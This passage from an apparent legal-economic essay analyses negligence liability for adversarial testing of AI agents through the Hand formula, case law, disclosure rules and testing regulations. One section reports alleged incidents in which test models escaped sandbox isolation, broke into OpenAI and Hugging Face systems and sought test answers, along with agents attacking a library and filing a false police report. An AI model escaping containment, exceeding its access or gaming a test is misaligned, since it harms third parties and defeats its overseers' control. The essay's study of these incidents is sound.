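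Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He gave no general rule about when a barge needs an attendant aboard, because the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. Because the owner was claiming damages, its carelessness reduced what it could recover. It bore a third of its loss from the sinking, and the two companies responsible for the tug each owed a third.

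For a firm that tests an AI agent, B is the cost of further testing and P × L is the expected harm that the testing would prevent. The formula matches the stopping rule in the economic models, except that the formula includes all harm to outsiders.

Scholars disagree about how much courts use the formula. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that they often rely on it. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, finds that judges compare costs and benefits mainly to stop juries from demanding too much, while jurors receive only general instructions about reasonable care. If Grady is right, the formula is a better predictor of which tests a court could require than of what a particular jury will decide.

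### The refund agent under the formula

Suppose the retailer stopped testing after 721 attempts, and a thief then used a weakness the tests had missed to redirect a customer's refund. The customer argues that a reasonable retailer would have made 5,000 attempts. On the discovery curve assumed earlier, the extra 4,279 attempts would have found about 2.8 more weaknesses.

| | $5 per attempt | $0.05 per attempt |
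|---|---|---|
| Extra attack spending | $21,400 | $200 |
| Handling 2.8 weaknesses | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total burden (B) | $28,400 | $7,200 |
| Expected harm averted (P × L) | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Is omitting the test negligent? | No | Yes |

The answer changes when the price of an attempt falls below about $1.63.

The burden should include handling because finding a weakness prevents no harm until someone fixes it. A court that counted only attack spending would put the burden at about $200 and might conclude that nearly any amount of testing was reasonable. At $0.05 per attempt, it would require about 144,000 attempts, twice the best number. The second 72,000 would find one more weakness and avert $5,000 of harm but cost $6,100 including handling. If handling cost $6,000 per weakness, a court applying the formula would never require anyone to search for weaknesses to repair, even if attempts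 were free.

The example assumes that the harm falls on other people. A retailer owes no damages for its own losses from refund fraud, although its failure to test might reduce what it could recover from the agent's developer, as happened to the barge owner. Liability matters most for firms that would otherwise bear little of the harm. In the earlier model, a retailer that bore 40 per cent of the harm had no reason to test, but it would have one if it expected to pay for the rest.

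Some of those losses may still fall outside negligence law. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses and leave them to contract law, although data breaches are an exception. A customer who loses a refund may therefore have to rely on the contract with the retailer.

The customer must also prove that the missing test would probably have prevented this particular harm. The extra 4,279 attempts would have been more likely than not to expose the weakness only if at least one in about 6,200 attempts triggers it. If the thief used a rarer weakness, the retailer could escape liability even though it tested too little.

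### Precautions that must be repeated

In a 1988 article, Grady argued that technology which depends on repeated precautions leads to more negligence claims. A fire escape is a durable precaution, because one purchase gives years of protection. A dialysis machine saves lives, but staff have to connect it properly and monitor it for every patient, and they can forget a step each time. Testing an agent is also a repeated precaution, because the agent needs new tests whenever its model, tools or instructions change.

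Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, distinguishes how many precautions courts require from how consistently people take them. The Hand formula might require an airline to inspect a cargo door only once per take-off. But even a reasonable inspector may forget once or twice in a lifetime, and courts usually treat each lapse as negligence. Grady calls this a pocket of strict liability, meaning liability that applies however careful someone has been.

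De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, turned the argument into a formal model. In their example, a nurse has to check a machine 500 times. Training the nurse to remember 99 per cent of the checks costs $5,000, and training the nurse to remember all of them costs $25,000. Each check costs $100, and in their calculation a missed check has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The total expected cost is $64,500 with the cheaper training and $75,000 with the more expensive training, so it makes sense to accept about five missed checks. Yet each missed check is negligent under the Hand formula, because spending $100 would have averted $2,000 of expected harm.

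The history of medicine is consistent with this theory. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Medical Liability Influenced by Technology* (2004) summarises a report by Peter Jacobson, who found that malpractice liability had developed closely alongside medical technology. Repeated precautions may not have caused the growth in claims, though, since technology also raises patients' expectations.

Automation prevents some of these lapses in agent testing. If the retailer's software blocks each new version until the tests have run, the tests become more like a fire escape, because nobody has to remember to run them. Staff still have to read the results each time. With 2,000 attempts a week and one false flag per thousand, they have to dismiss 104 false flags a year without also dismissing a real weakness. If they do dismiss a real one, an injured customer's lawyer will see from the records that the retailer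 had already found it.

The fear of such lawsuits can cause further lapses. De Mot and Depoorter describe a doctor who checks one machine every ten minutes to avoid being sued and becomes more likely to forget another. Someone who must justify every flag they dismiss may likewise have less time for the serious ones. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat add that liability for reasonable lapses distorts how much care people take and can make them switch activities even when doing so is inefficient.

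Grady's later work gives firms more reason for optimism. By 2019, he had found that American courts increasingly let juries forgive isolated lapses. He also distinguishes a bad plan from a mistake in carrying out a good one. A surgeon who never counts sponges has a bad plan, while one who usually counts them but once miscounts has made a mistake. In a 2012 Georgia case, a nightclub's guards searched every customer in two stages but missed a weapon that a customer then used in an attack. The court ruled for the club, and Grady infers that making firms pay for every lapse in an elaborate plan would punish investment in safety.

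The retailer would therefore be in a stronger position with a written plan for when tests run, who reads the results and how quickly staff fix serious weaknesses. It still can't rely on a jury to excuse a single lapse. Most common-law countries outside the United States no longer use juries in negligence cases.

### When it pays not to know

A firm may be better off not knowing its agent's weaknesses. Suppose all the harm falls on customers, and courts hold the retailer liable only for weaknesses it knew about. At $0.05 per attempt, the best amount of testing and repair would cost it $44,000, while remaining ignorant would cost nothing. If courts also hold it liable for weaknesses it should have found, ignorance exposes it to about $80,700 in damages, so testing is cheaper. American law on dangerous premises already takes the second approach. Under a rule Grady quotes, landowners can be liable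 to visitors for dangers they know about or would discover with reasonable care.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, formally analysed how liability rules affect a firm's incentive to learn about risks. According to the summary of his results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, a firm has the right incentive under strict liability because it pays for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, the incentive depends on details such as whether courts examine the decision to seek information or only the care that followed. Kaplow and Shavell (1992) warned that negligence could also lead firms to spend too much on information, because a firm that learns how to meet the standard escapes liability.

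Insurance can again discourage firms from testing their agents. Suppose a test would show, with equal probability, that an agent is risky, with a fair premium of $9,000, or safe, with a premium of $1,000. An untested firm would pay $5,000. Testing leaves the average premium unchanged but exposes the firm to the risk of paying $9,000, so a risk-averse firm may prefer not to test unless the result would help it prevent enough harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can happen even when information is free, so cheaper attacks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Insurers can partly restore the incentive to test by raising premiums after claims.

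A duty to publish results can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't hide bad results, so testing is worth less to it.

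In a simplified version of the model, an agent costs nothing to supply, and potential customers value it at anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly. It causes either no harm or $40 of harm to each user, with equal probability, and the developer isn't liable. Knowing which is true is worth $1 per potential customer to the developer if it must publish the result, and at least $4.50 if it can stay silent. The developer would therefore skip a test that cost $3 per potential customer if it had to publish, but would run the test under either rule if the price fell to 3 cents.

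Cheap attacks thus weaken the case against mandatory disclosure but don't eliminate it. In 1985, Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose can deter testing even when the test is free. If firms must publish whatever they find, buyers assume a silent firm hasn't tested, and they judge it less harshly than one that might be hiding something. Handling costs can also outweigh the value of a cheap test.

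Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers learn the bad news that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and more good news. The same is true under negligence, because firms that take due care don't pay for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference, since firms compensate buyers for any harm.

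### Who should test

In accident law, Guido Calabresi's principle of the cheapest cost avoider places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For an agent product that 500 retailers use, this is often the developer. A search of 5,000 attempts at $0.05 each costs the developer $250. If every retailer repeats the search, they pay $125,000 in total. Triaging and trying to fix a single weakness separately would cost the 500 retailers much more, up to $1.25 million in total.

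The developer can also inspect the agent's reasoning, compare attacks across customers and retrain the model, while a deployer that rents the model usually can't do any of this.

The case for expecting the retailer, rather than the developer, to take precautions is stronger when a weakness depends on that retailer's refund policy, tools or customer records. To test for such weaknesses, the developer would need a separate sandbox for every retailer and someone who knew what each one considers a correct refund. The retailer has this information, can remove a tool or limit what the payment software allows, and decides whether the agent is worth using.

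Making only the developer or only the deployer responsible could leave the other with too little reason to be careful. The barge case shows that courts can divide a loss when several parties could have helped prevent it. Htin proposes dividing duties for AI in a similar way. Developers would have to show that their systems are technically robust, deployers would have to design effective human oversight and train their staff for failures, and both would have to monitor systems in use and report failures.

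A sensible division of testing would make the developer responsible for the model and the agent's standard tools, and the deployer responsible for what it adds. The deployer can do its part only if the developer provides a test copy, shares relevant results and gives warning of changes to the model. Terms of service that assign all testing to the deployer may not protect the developer from claims by injured outsiders. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and that this duty doesn't come from a contract, though contracts can sometimes limit it.

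A small deployer can't reasonably be expected to run a full testing programme. Suppose a florist rents an agent that can issue refunds of up to $50, and 1,000 test attempts would cost $50 and find ten weaknesses, each causing $500 of harm a year. Handling all ten at $2,500 each would cost $25,000 and avert only $5,000 of harm a year, so under the formula the florist doesn't have to handle them all.

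The florist may still be negligent if it ignores a cheaper precaution. If a technician would charge $500 to restrict refunds to the original payment card, and this would prevent most of the $5,000 of harm, the florist would have to add the restriction under the formula. The florist can also ask the developer for test results, try a few known attacks after each change and keep a log of refunds. If the developer has no results to share, as seems likely for many agents, the florist has more reason to limit the agent's tools.

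Inexperience would be a weak excuse. Choi explains that the standard is objective and would expect an unpaid hobbyist to know what any reasonable AI modeller knows. But courts consider the setting, so a florist that only uses an agent wouldn't need the knowledge of someone who builds one.

### Can courts define reasonable testing?

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care. One of their examples is a company that releases a powerful system without carefully testing how criminals could misuse it. Courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but a developer that publishes its own prompt-injection rates would struggle to call such attacks unforeseeable. The outcome could still vary between states, because some courts have protected manufacturers, such as gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

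It is harder to say how much testing the duty requires. Choi notes that attempts to define reasonable software development have failed for decades, with rival camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer. Fathom, which works on AI governance, objects that jurors without technical expertise may have to judge which tests a company should have chosen ten years earlier. The experiments on agents support this concern by showing that a stronger attacker can reverse the ranking of two models. A court therefore learns little from the number of attack attempts unless it also knows who or what made them.

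Choi suggests that courts could judge AI developers by customary care, as they do doctors. Courts would then accept any established school of practice, including a minority one, and hold developers liable for practices that are obviously unacceptable. Juries would not have to choose between respectable methods. But if few deployers test their agents, a similar standard for deployers could excuse the failure to test, even though cheap testing has made that failure unreasonable.

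Ordinary negligence law gives custom less weight. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't rule out negligence, according to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, quoted in Open Casebook's *Class 12*. Parchomovsky and Stein argued in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that even this much reliance on custom penalises innovation, because a firm with a new method lacks the protection a conventional firm has. A retailer that replaced its yearly penetration test with weekly automated attacks might become safer but find its choice harder to defend after an incident. The Hand formula could help the retailer if it kept records showing that the new method found more serious weaknesses for the same money.

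Fathom wants experts to set standards of care and update them constantly. Htin would treat compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and would presume a developer negligent if it couldn't show compliance after an unexplained harm. This would make B, the burden of precaution, easier to measure, since it would be the cost of complying. However, a standard that requires only documented tests could leave out the most expensive part of the work, because a firm could run every required attack and file the results without repairing anything.

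In an ordinary case, the injured person names a precaution that the firm omitted, and the court decides whether it was worth taking, so the court may not need to identify the best test. Experts can disagree about the best attacker and still agree that a firm should have tested a new payment tool before giving it to an agent. Small errors in the number of attempts also cost little, as the refund example showed. An error in estimating the harm or the handling cost could matter much more.

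Courts can also excuse a firm for failing to prevent a danger it couldn't have known about. Grady describes an English case from 1856 in which a water company escaped liability after its hydrants failed in an exceptional frost, because the system was too new for anyone to have learned of the danger. Choi similarly doubts that reasonable care includes cutting-edge research that few developers use. This excuse weakens once an attack becomes well known. Htin would treat failure to patch a known weakness as negligence, because updating software costs much less than recalling cars. That comparison covers the cost of delivering a fix but not the cost of deciding what it should be, which can be considerable when the fix changes who gets a refund.

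The relevant price is the one the firm faced when it decided whether to test. If an attempt cost $5 then and $0.05 by the time of the trial, stopping at 721 attempts was still reasonable. Jurors used to the later price may find that hard to accept.

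## Court cases about tests that were not run

Courts have rarely, if ever, decided whether a firm should have tested its AI agent adversarially before deploying it. The closest precedents involve other cheap ways to detect danger, and the best known is about radios on tugboats.

### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio weather forecast. The captains of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* had their own radios, but neither was working.

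The tugs' owner argued at trial, in *New England Coal and Coke Co v Northern Barge Corp*, that it had no duty to carry a radio. It lost there and again on appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the Hand formula, found that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The barges had also been unfit for the voyage, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half the damages for their loss.

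Lawyers usually cite the case for the rule that following industry custom is no defence. Hand ruled on the narrower ground that tug owners had no custom about radios, and that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. Richard Epstein argued in 1992 that the owner's position was weaker still, because the trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, although captains usually bought their own. On that reading, the owner lost because it had fallen behind its industry.

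If competitors of the retailer with the refund agent already test their agents after every change, an injured customer needs only the narrow ground that the retailer fell short of common practice. The customer has a harder case if hardly any competitors do, because a court would have to find the whole industry's practice negligent.

The tug case also had unusually good evidence that the precaution would have worked. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like that evening's forecast. A customer suing the retailer could try to get similar evidence by running the omitted test on the old version of the agent and counting how often it exposed the weakness, but only if someone had kept that version's model, instructions and tools.

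### An eye test for a rare disease

Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959, when they fitted her with contact lenses. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure usually damages the optic nerve, and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

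Experts for both sides testified that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. About 1 in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease, compared with 2 or 3 per cent of older people. The doctors won at trial and in the first appeal.

The Washington Supreme Court reversed. Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, wrote for the majority that the test was simple, relatively inexpensive, harmless if the condition of the eye permitted it, and certain to detect the disease, and that reasonable prudence therefore required it regardless of the profession's usual practice. The court found the doctors negligent as a matter of law and ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages.

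Three judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about calling the doctors negligent, because the doctors had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. Justice Utter thought that making them pay came close to strict liability. He would have imposed strict liability anyway, because a short test could have prevented an irreversible loss.

The majority did not estimate the cost of testing everyone. At a hypothetical $5 per test, testing 25,000 young patients to find one case would cost $125,000, not counting any follow-up. That could still be worth paying to save someone's sight, but it is far more than the $5 it would have cost to test Helling alone.

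Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, criticised the court for oversimplifying the eye-pressure test for glaucoma. The test occasionally scratched the cornea. Some people with high pressure did not have glaucoma, so a high reading led to more tests, and a normal reading did not rule the disease out. Many other examinations were just as simple and cheap, including blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms. A broad reading of the ruling would require doctors to give all of them to every patient. Peizer also noted that another Washington court had accepted a surgical procedure with a 0.75 per cent chance of perforating the patient's throat passage, almost 190 times the chance that a young patient had glaucoma.

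False alarms can also change the result for an AI agent. Suppose one attempt in 25,000 exposes a particular weakness in the refund agent. At $0.05 per attempt, finding the weakness costs $1,250 on average, and handling it costs another $2,500. The total of $3,750 is less than the $5,000 of harm the weakness would cause, so not searching would be negligent under the Hand formula. But if the scorer wrongly flags one attempt in 1,000, staff also have to review 25 false flags at $200 each. The total rises to $8,750, and skipping the search becomes reasonable unless the same attempts would also find other weaknesses.

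After an injury, a court knows which attempt would have succeeded and that it would have cost five cents. It can easily overlook that the retailer would have had to pay for all the other attempts as well.

### What happened after Helling

Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* within about a year with a 1975 statute that required a patient to prove that a doctor "failed to exercise that degree of skill, care and learning possessed by" others in the profession. According to a legislative report that Peizer quotes, the aim was to restore the law as it stood before *Helling*.

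The statute did not achieve this. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), a 54-year-old woman had complained of blurriness and gaps in her vision. Her severe short sight doubled her risk of glaucoma, and her doctor had measured her eye pressure. The same court ruled that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual practice. The statute's wording left room for this, because doctors may possess skill and learning that they don't routinely use. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the court kept the rule but said that patients would generally need expert testimony to show what a prudent doctor would have done.

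It is doubtful that *Helling* changed what doctors did. Jerry Wiley surveyed ophthalmologists for a 1981 article and found that many in Washington had already been testing younger patients before the ruling. If so, the experts at the trial may have described what the profession required instead of what its members did. But the survey relied on doctors' memories of their practice several years earlier, and they had a reason to remember themselves as careful.

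Courts elsewhere have mostly declined to follow *Helling*, so it will probably have little direct influence on AI cases. But courts usually defer to doctors because doctors have a long-established body of professional practice, which deployers of AI agents lack. A court could therefore reject *Helling* for doctors and still apply *The T.J. Hooper* to a retailer that deploys an agent.

### An update that crashed on arrival

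On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million in losses. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on one computer first.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims against CrowdStrike including gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. The gross negligence claim matters because CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited Delta's damages, and such limits may not cover gross negligence. At this stage the judge had to assume that Delta's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was negligent or that it caused all of Delta's losses. CrowdStrike blames much of the disruption on Delta's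 slow recovery.

According to CrowdStrike's own review, published in August 2024, the company had tested its software but missed a mismatch between two parts. One part expected 21 pieces of input and the other supplied only 20. The earlier tests accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the mismatch had no effect. An automated checker then approved the July update, and CrowdStrike released it to customers without a staged rollout. A deployer can make the same mistake by checking the format of its agent's new instructions without running the agent.

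If Delta is right, the omitted test was as inexpensive and conclusive as the court in *Helling* believed the eye test was. The update crashed affected machines almost at once, so one trial would probably have been enough. The case is much harder when only one attempt in 25,000 exposes a weakness. A court could call it grossly negligent to give an agent a new payment tool without testing a single refund, but still accept a limited search for rare attacks.

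### "Reasonable" security

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a law against unfair business practices to bring cases against companies with poor data security. A practice is unfair under this law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Weighing injury against benefits is close to the comparison in the Hand formula, although the FTC doesn't have to prove a private negligence claim.

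Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored payment card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls, and that the thieves had taken data on more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that it had not been told what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, holding that the law gave companies fair notice that they had to weigh likely harm against the cost of better security, and that Wyndham had particular reason to know this after the second break-in. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

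A retailer that has already lost money because someone manipulated its AI agent into issuing a refund will find it harder to defend skipping the next test. The incident raises the estimated probability of harm and makes it less credible for the retailer to claim that a later loss was a surprise.

A file-sharing program on an employee's computer at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, exposed a file with data on about 9,300 people. The FTC's complaint alleged that LabMD had not used readily available measures, such as penetration tests, to find weaknesses in its network. In 2016, the commission found the laboratory's security unreasonable and ordered it to set up a reasonable security programme.

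An appeals court threw out the order in 2018. The court assumed without deciding that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company which specific acts to stop. A court could not punish LabMD for disobeying such an unclear order.

The two rulings are compatible because Wyndham's case was about whether a company could be sued under a general standard, and LabMD's was about what an order could require afterwards. Together they make it difficult in practice to get a court to order better testing of an agent. An order to "test adequately" may be too vague to enforce, while an order to "make 5,000 attempts after every change" is clear but could soon require the wrong test.

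### When the test causes the harm

OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026, experimental models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

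California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

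No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones.

California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. Because it hasn't sued for negligence, the case may never produce a ruling on the care that testers owe. But ordinary negligence principles already apply to activities that put outsiders at foreseeable risk, which include running a test if the model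 can escape and attack someone. The attorney general's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

This adds a cost that the price per attempt does not include. Suppose that one attempt in ten million on the refund agent lets the attacking model escape the sandbox and do $1 million of damage to third parties. The expected damage is $0.10 per attempt, twice the price of the attempt. If the retailer has to pay for the damage, the best number of attempts falls from about 72,000 to about 24,000. Containment that removed the risk would be worth about $4,000 to the retailer.

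A firm can therefore be careless by testing too little or by testing without adequate containment. More attempts help find weaknesses in the agent, while isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the run protect outsiders from the test.

Four non-profit groups go further in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleging that the defendants, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, have no reliable method of controlling their systems. Citing press reports, the groups list other incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If they could prove that allegation, better sandboxes would not be enough, and the dispute would be about whether the companies should run some experiments at all.

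*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes strict liability for harm that even careful firms can't prevent, a rule American law already applies to blasting with dynamite. Courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable testing, and the company hosting a model and the company using it could each be liable for the full loss. Porcaro acknowledges one obstacle, which is that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten injury or physical damage, while the known harm from the July attack was to data.

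Strict liability would also apply to valuable tests, so a developer might test less unless it expected to pay for harm from an untested product too.

### Chatbots and driving systems

Most other AI suits about testing concern harm to users. According to the Associated Press, at least eight US states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California's new case. The states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. Florida alleges that OpenAI put speed to market before safety and ignored repeated expert warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

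The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before a Google event. They also object that OpenAI relied on tests of single messages, although their son had talked to the chatbot for months. If they can prove this, the form of the tests would matter more than their number, because single-message tests can't show how a model behaves late in a long conversation, however many are run.

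Such allegations are hard to prove. A family has to show that a longer test would probably have exposed the dangerous behaviour, that OpenAI would then have changed the model, and that the change would have prevented the death.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her companion. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. It found the system's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, but it didn't have to identify a test that Tesla should have run. Other developers may therefore learn little about how much testing is enough, even from a verdict against a company.

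### Standards and expert witnesses

A developer that follows a published testing standard can still be found negligent. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions and found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive proof of reasonable care, while failure to comply was rarely enough on its own to prove negligence. Legislation can change this by giving a standard legal force.

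Courts asked whether the standard applied to the defendant and the danger in the case, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. A standard for securing a company's network, for example, might not cover whether an agent should believe a customer who claims to have a manager's approval. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards, because standards bodies are writing them before anyone has much experience of accidents. Their sample was fairly small, and cases that settle don't produce reported decisions, so the sample may not represent disputes in general.

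Courts often hear about standards from expert witnesses, and judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable. Reliability could be hard to show in a case about an AI agent. An expert might testify that 5,000 attempts would have exposed the weakness that injured a customer. But if the expert used an attacking model from 2028, the result would be weak evidence of what the retailer could have found in 2026.

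Companies' own documents can also become evidence. In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects courts to judge reasonable care from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, internal policies and expert testimony. She warns that injured people may present an ambitious public statement as a duty the company set for itself and failed to meet. California's complaint already alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. If the retailer promises to test its agent after every change but skips half the tests, it may be worse off in court than if it had promised monthly tests and run them all.

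Och recommends that firms have realistic policies and evidence that staff carried them out. Records of each version of the agent and of human reviews can also help establish which system caused an injury.

### Liability without negligence in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software such as AI systems, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so passing a reasonable number of tests is not a defence in itself.

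Individuals can claim under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A customer whose family photographs are deleted by an agent might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund goes to a thief would need another legal basis.

The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. Industry custom is therefore an even weaker defense for a developer than it was for the tugs' owner.

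The price of a test also matters less than in negligence law. Under negligence law, the retailer in the earlier example could reasonably refuse to make 5,000 attempts at $5 each but not at $0.05 each. If those attempts would have revealed a defect, it was discoverable at either price, so the defence would probably fail in both cases. Better attacking models can still weaken the defence by making it possible to discover defects that no earlier method could have found.

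*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the previous directive, suggests how narrow the defence can be. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some before any test could identify infected blood. The High Court rejected the defence because the suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection, even if they couldn't tell which bags. By analogy, a developer that knows about prompt injection might be liable for a particular attack that no test had found. EU courts don't have to follow that ruling, and they may treat an unknown attack as a new defect rather than an example of a known one.

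If a manufacturer still controls a product after launch, for example by updating an agent remotely, the relevant knowledge includes discoveries made since the launch. A developer whose agent was safe by the standards of December 2026 could therefore lose the defence a year later if researchers had since published an attack and the developer had not changed the agent.

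## What testing rules require and what they could require

Laws that require firms to test their systems are older than AI agents, and most set testing schedules that suit the price of human testers. Few AI rules require adversarial testing, and those that do mainly apply to developers of the most powerful models. A retailer that uses an AI agent for refunds may therefore have more testing duties from handling card numbers or offering credit than from using AI.

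### Schedules written for human testers

The US Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that the FTC supervises, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. It also covers retailers that issue their own credit cards, so it could apply to the refund agent's owner. An older version, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), required firms to "regularly test or otherwise monitor" their safeguards but set no interval. The FTC amended the rule in December 2021 to add a timetable.

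The current text of *§ 314.4 Elements* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lets firms choose between continuous monitoring of their information systems and periodic testing. A firm that chooses periodic testing must run a penetration test every year and scan for publicly known weaknesses at least every six months, with extra scans after material changes to the business.

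This choice lets a firm switch to continuous monitoring once it costs less than a yearly test, without waiting for the FTC to amend the rule. But monitoring here means detecting changes that may create vulnerabilities, not attacking the system. The retailer could log every change to its agent's tools and never find out whether a customer can talk the agent into a forbidden refund. The rule also requires firms to check that their key safeguards work, but doesn't specify how.

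Firms that rent software must also have procedures for testing the security of outside applications that handle customer information, and they must periodically assess their service providers. A card-issuing retailer therefore can't just trust the developer of its agent, as most organisations in Cobalt's survey seemed to trust their vendors. The person in charge of security must report test results to the board at least once a year. A separate section exempts firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from the testing timetable and the board report.

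Other rules set different intervals:

| Rule | Who must test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-card industry standard (PCI DSS) | Many firms that handle card data | A penetration test every year and after significant changes, plus scans every three months |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Larger financial firms that supervisors select | A simulated attack on live systems at least every three years |
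| US guidance on medical-device security | Makers of devices that contain software | Fuzzing and penetration testing before approval, with no set number of inputs |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | "Effective and regular tests", with no set interval; the main duties start in December 2027 |

The card standard is private and binds firms through their contracts, and the medical-device guidance is a recommendation that manufacturers have strong reasons to follow.

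The required intervals are generally longer for more expensive tests. Suppose eight new weaknesses appear in a firm's systems each year, and each causes $5,000 of harm a year until a test finds it. If the firm tests every T years, a weakness goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the delay costs the firm $20,000 × T a year. If one test costs C, the total yearly cost is C/T + 20,000T, which is lowest when T = √(C/20,000).

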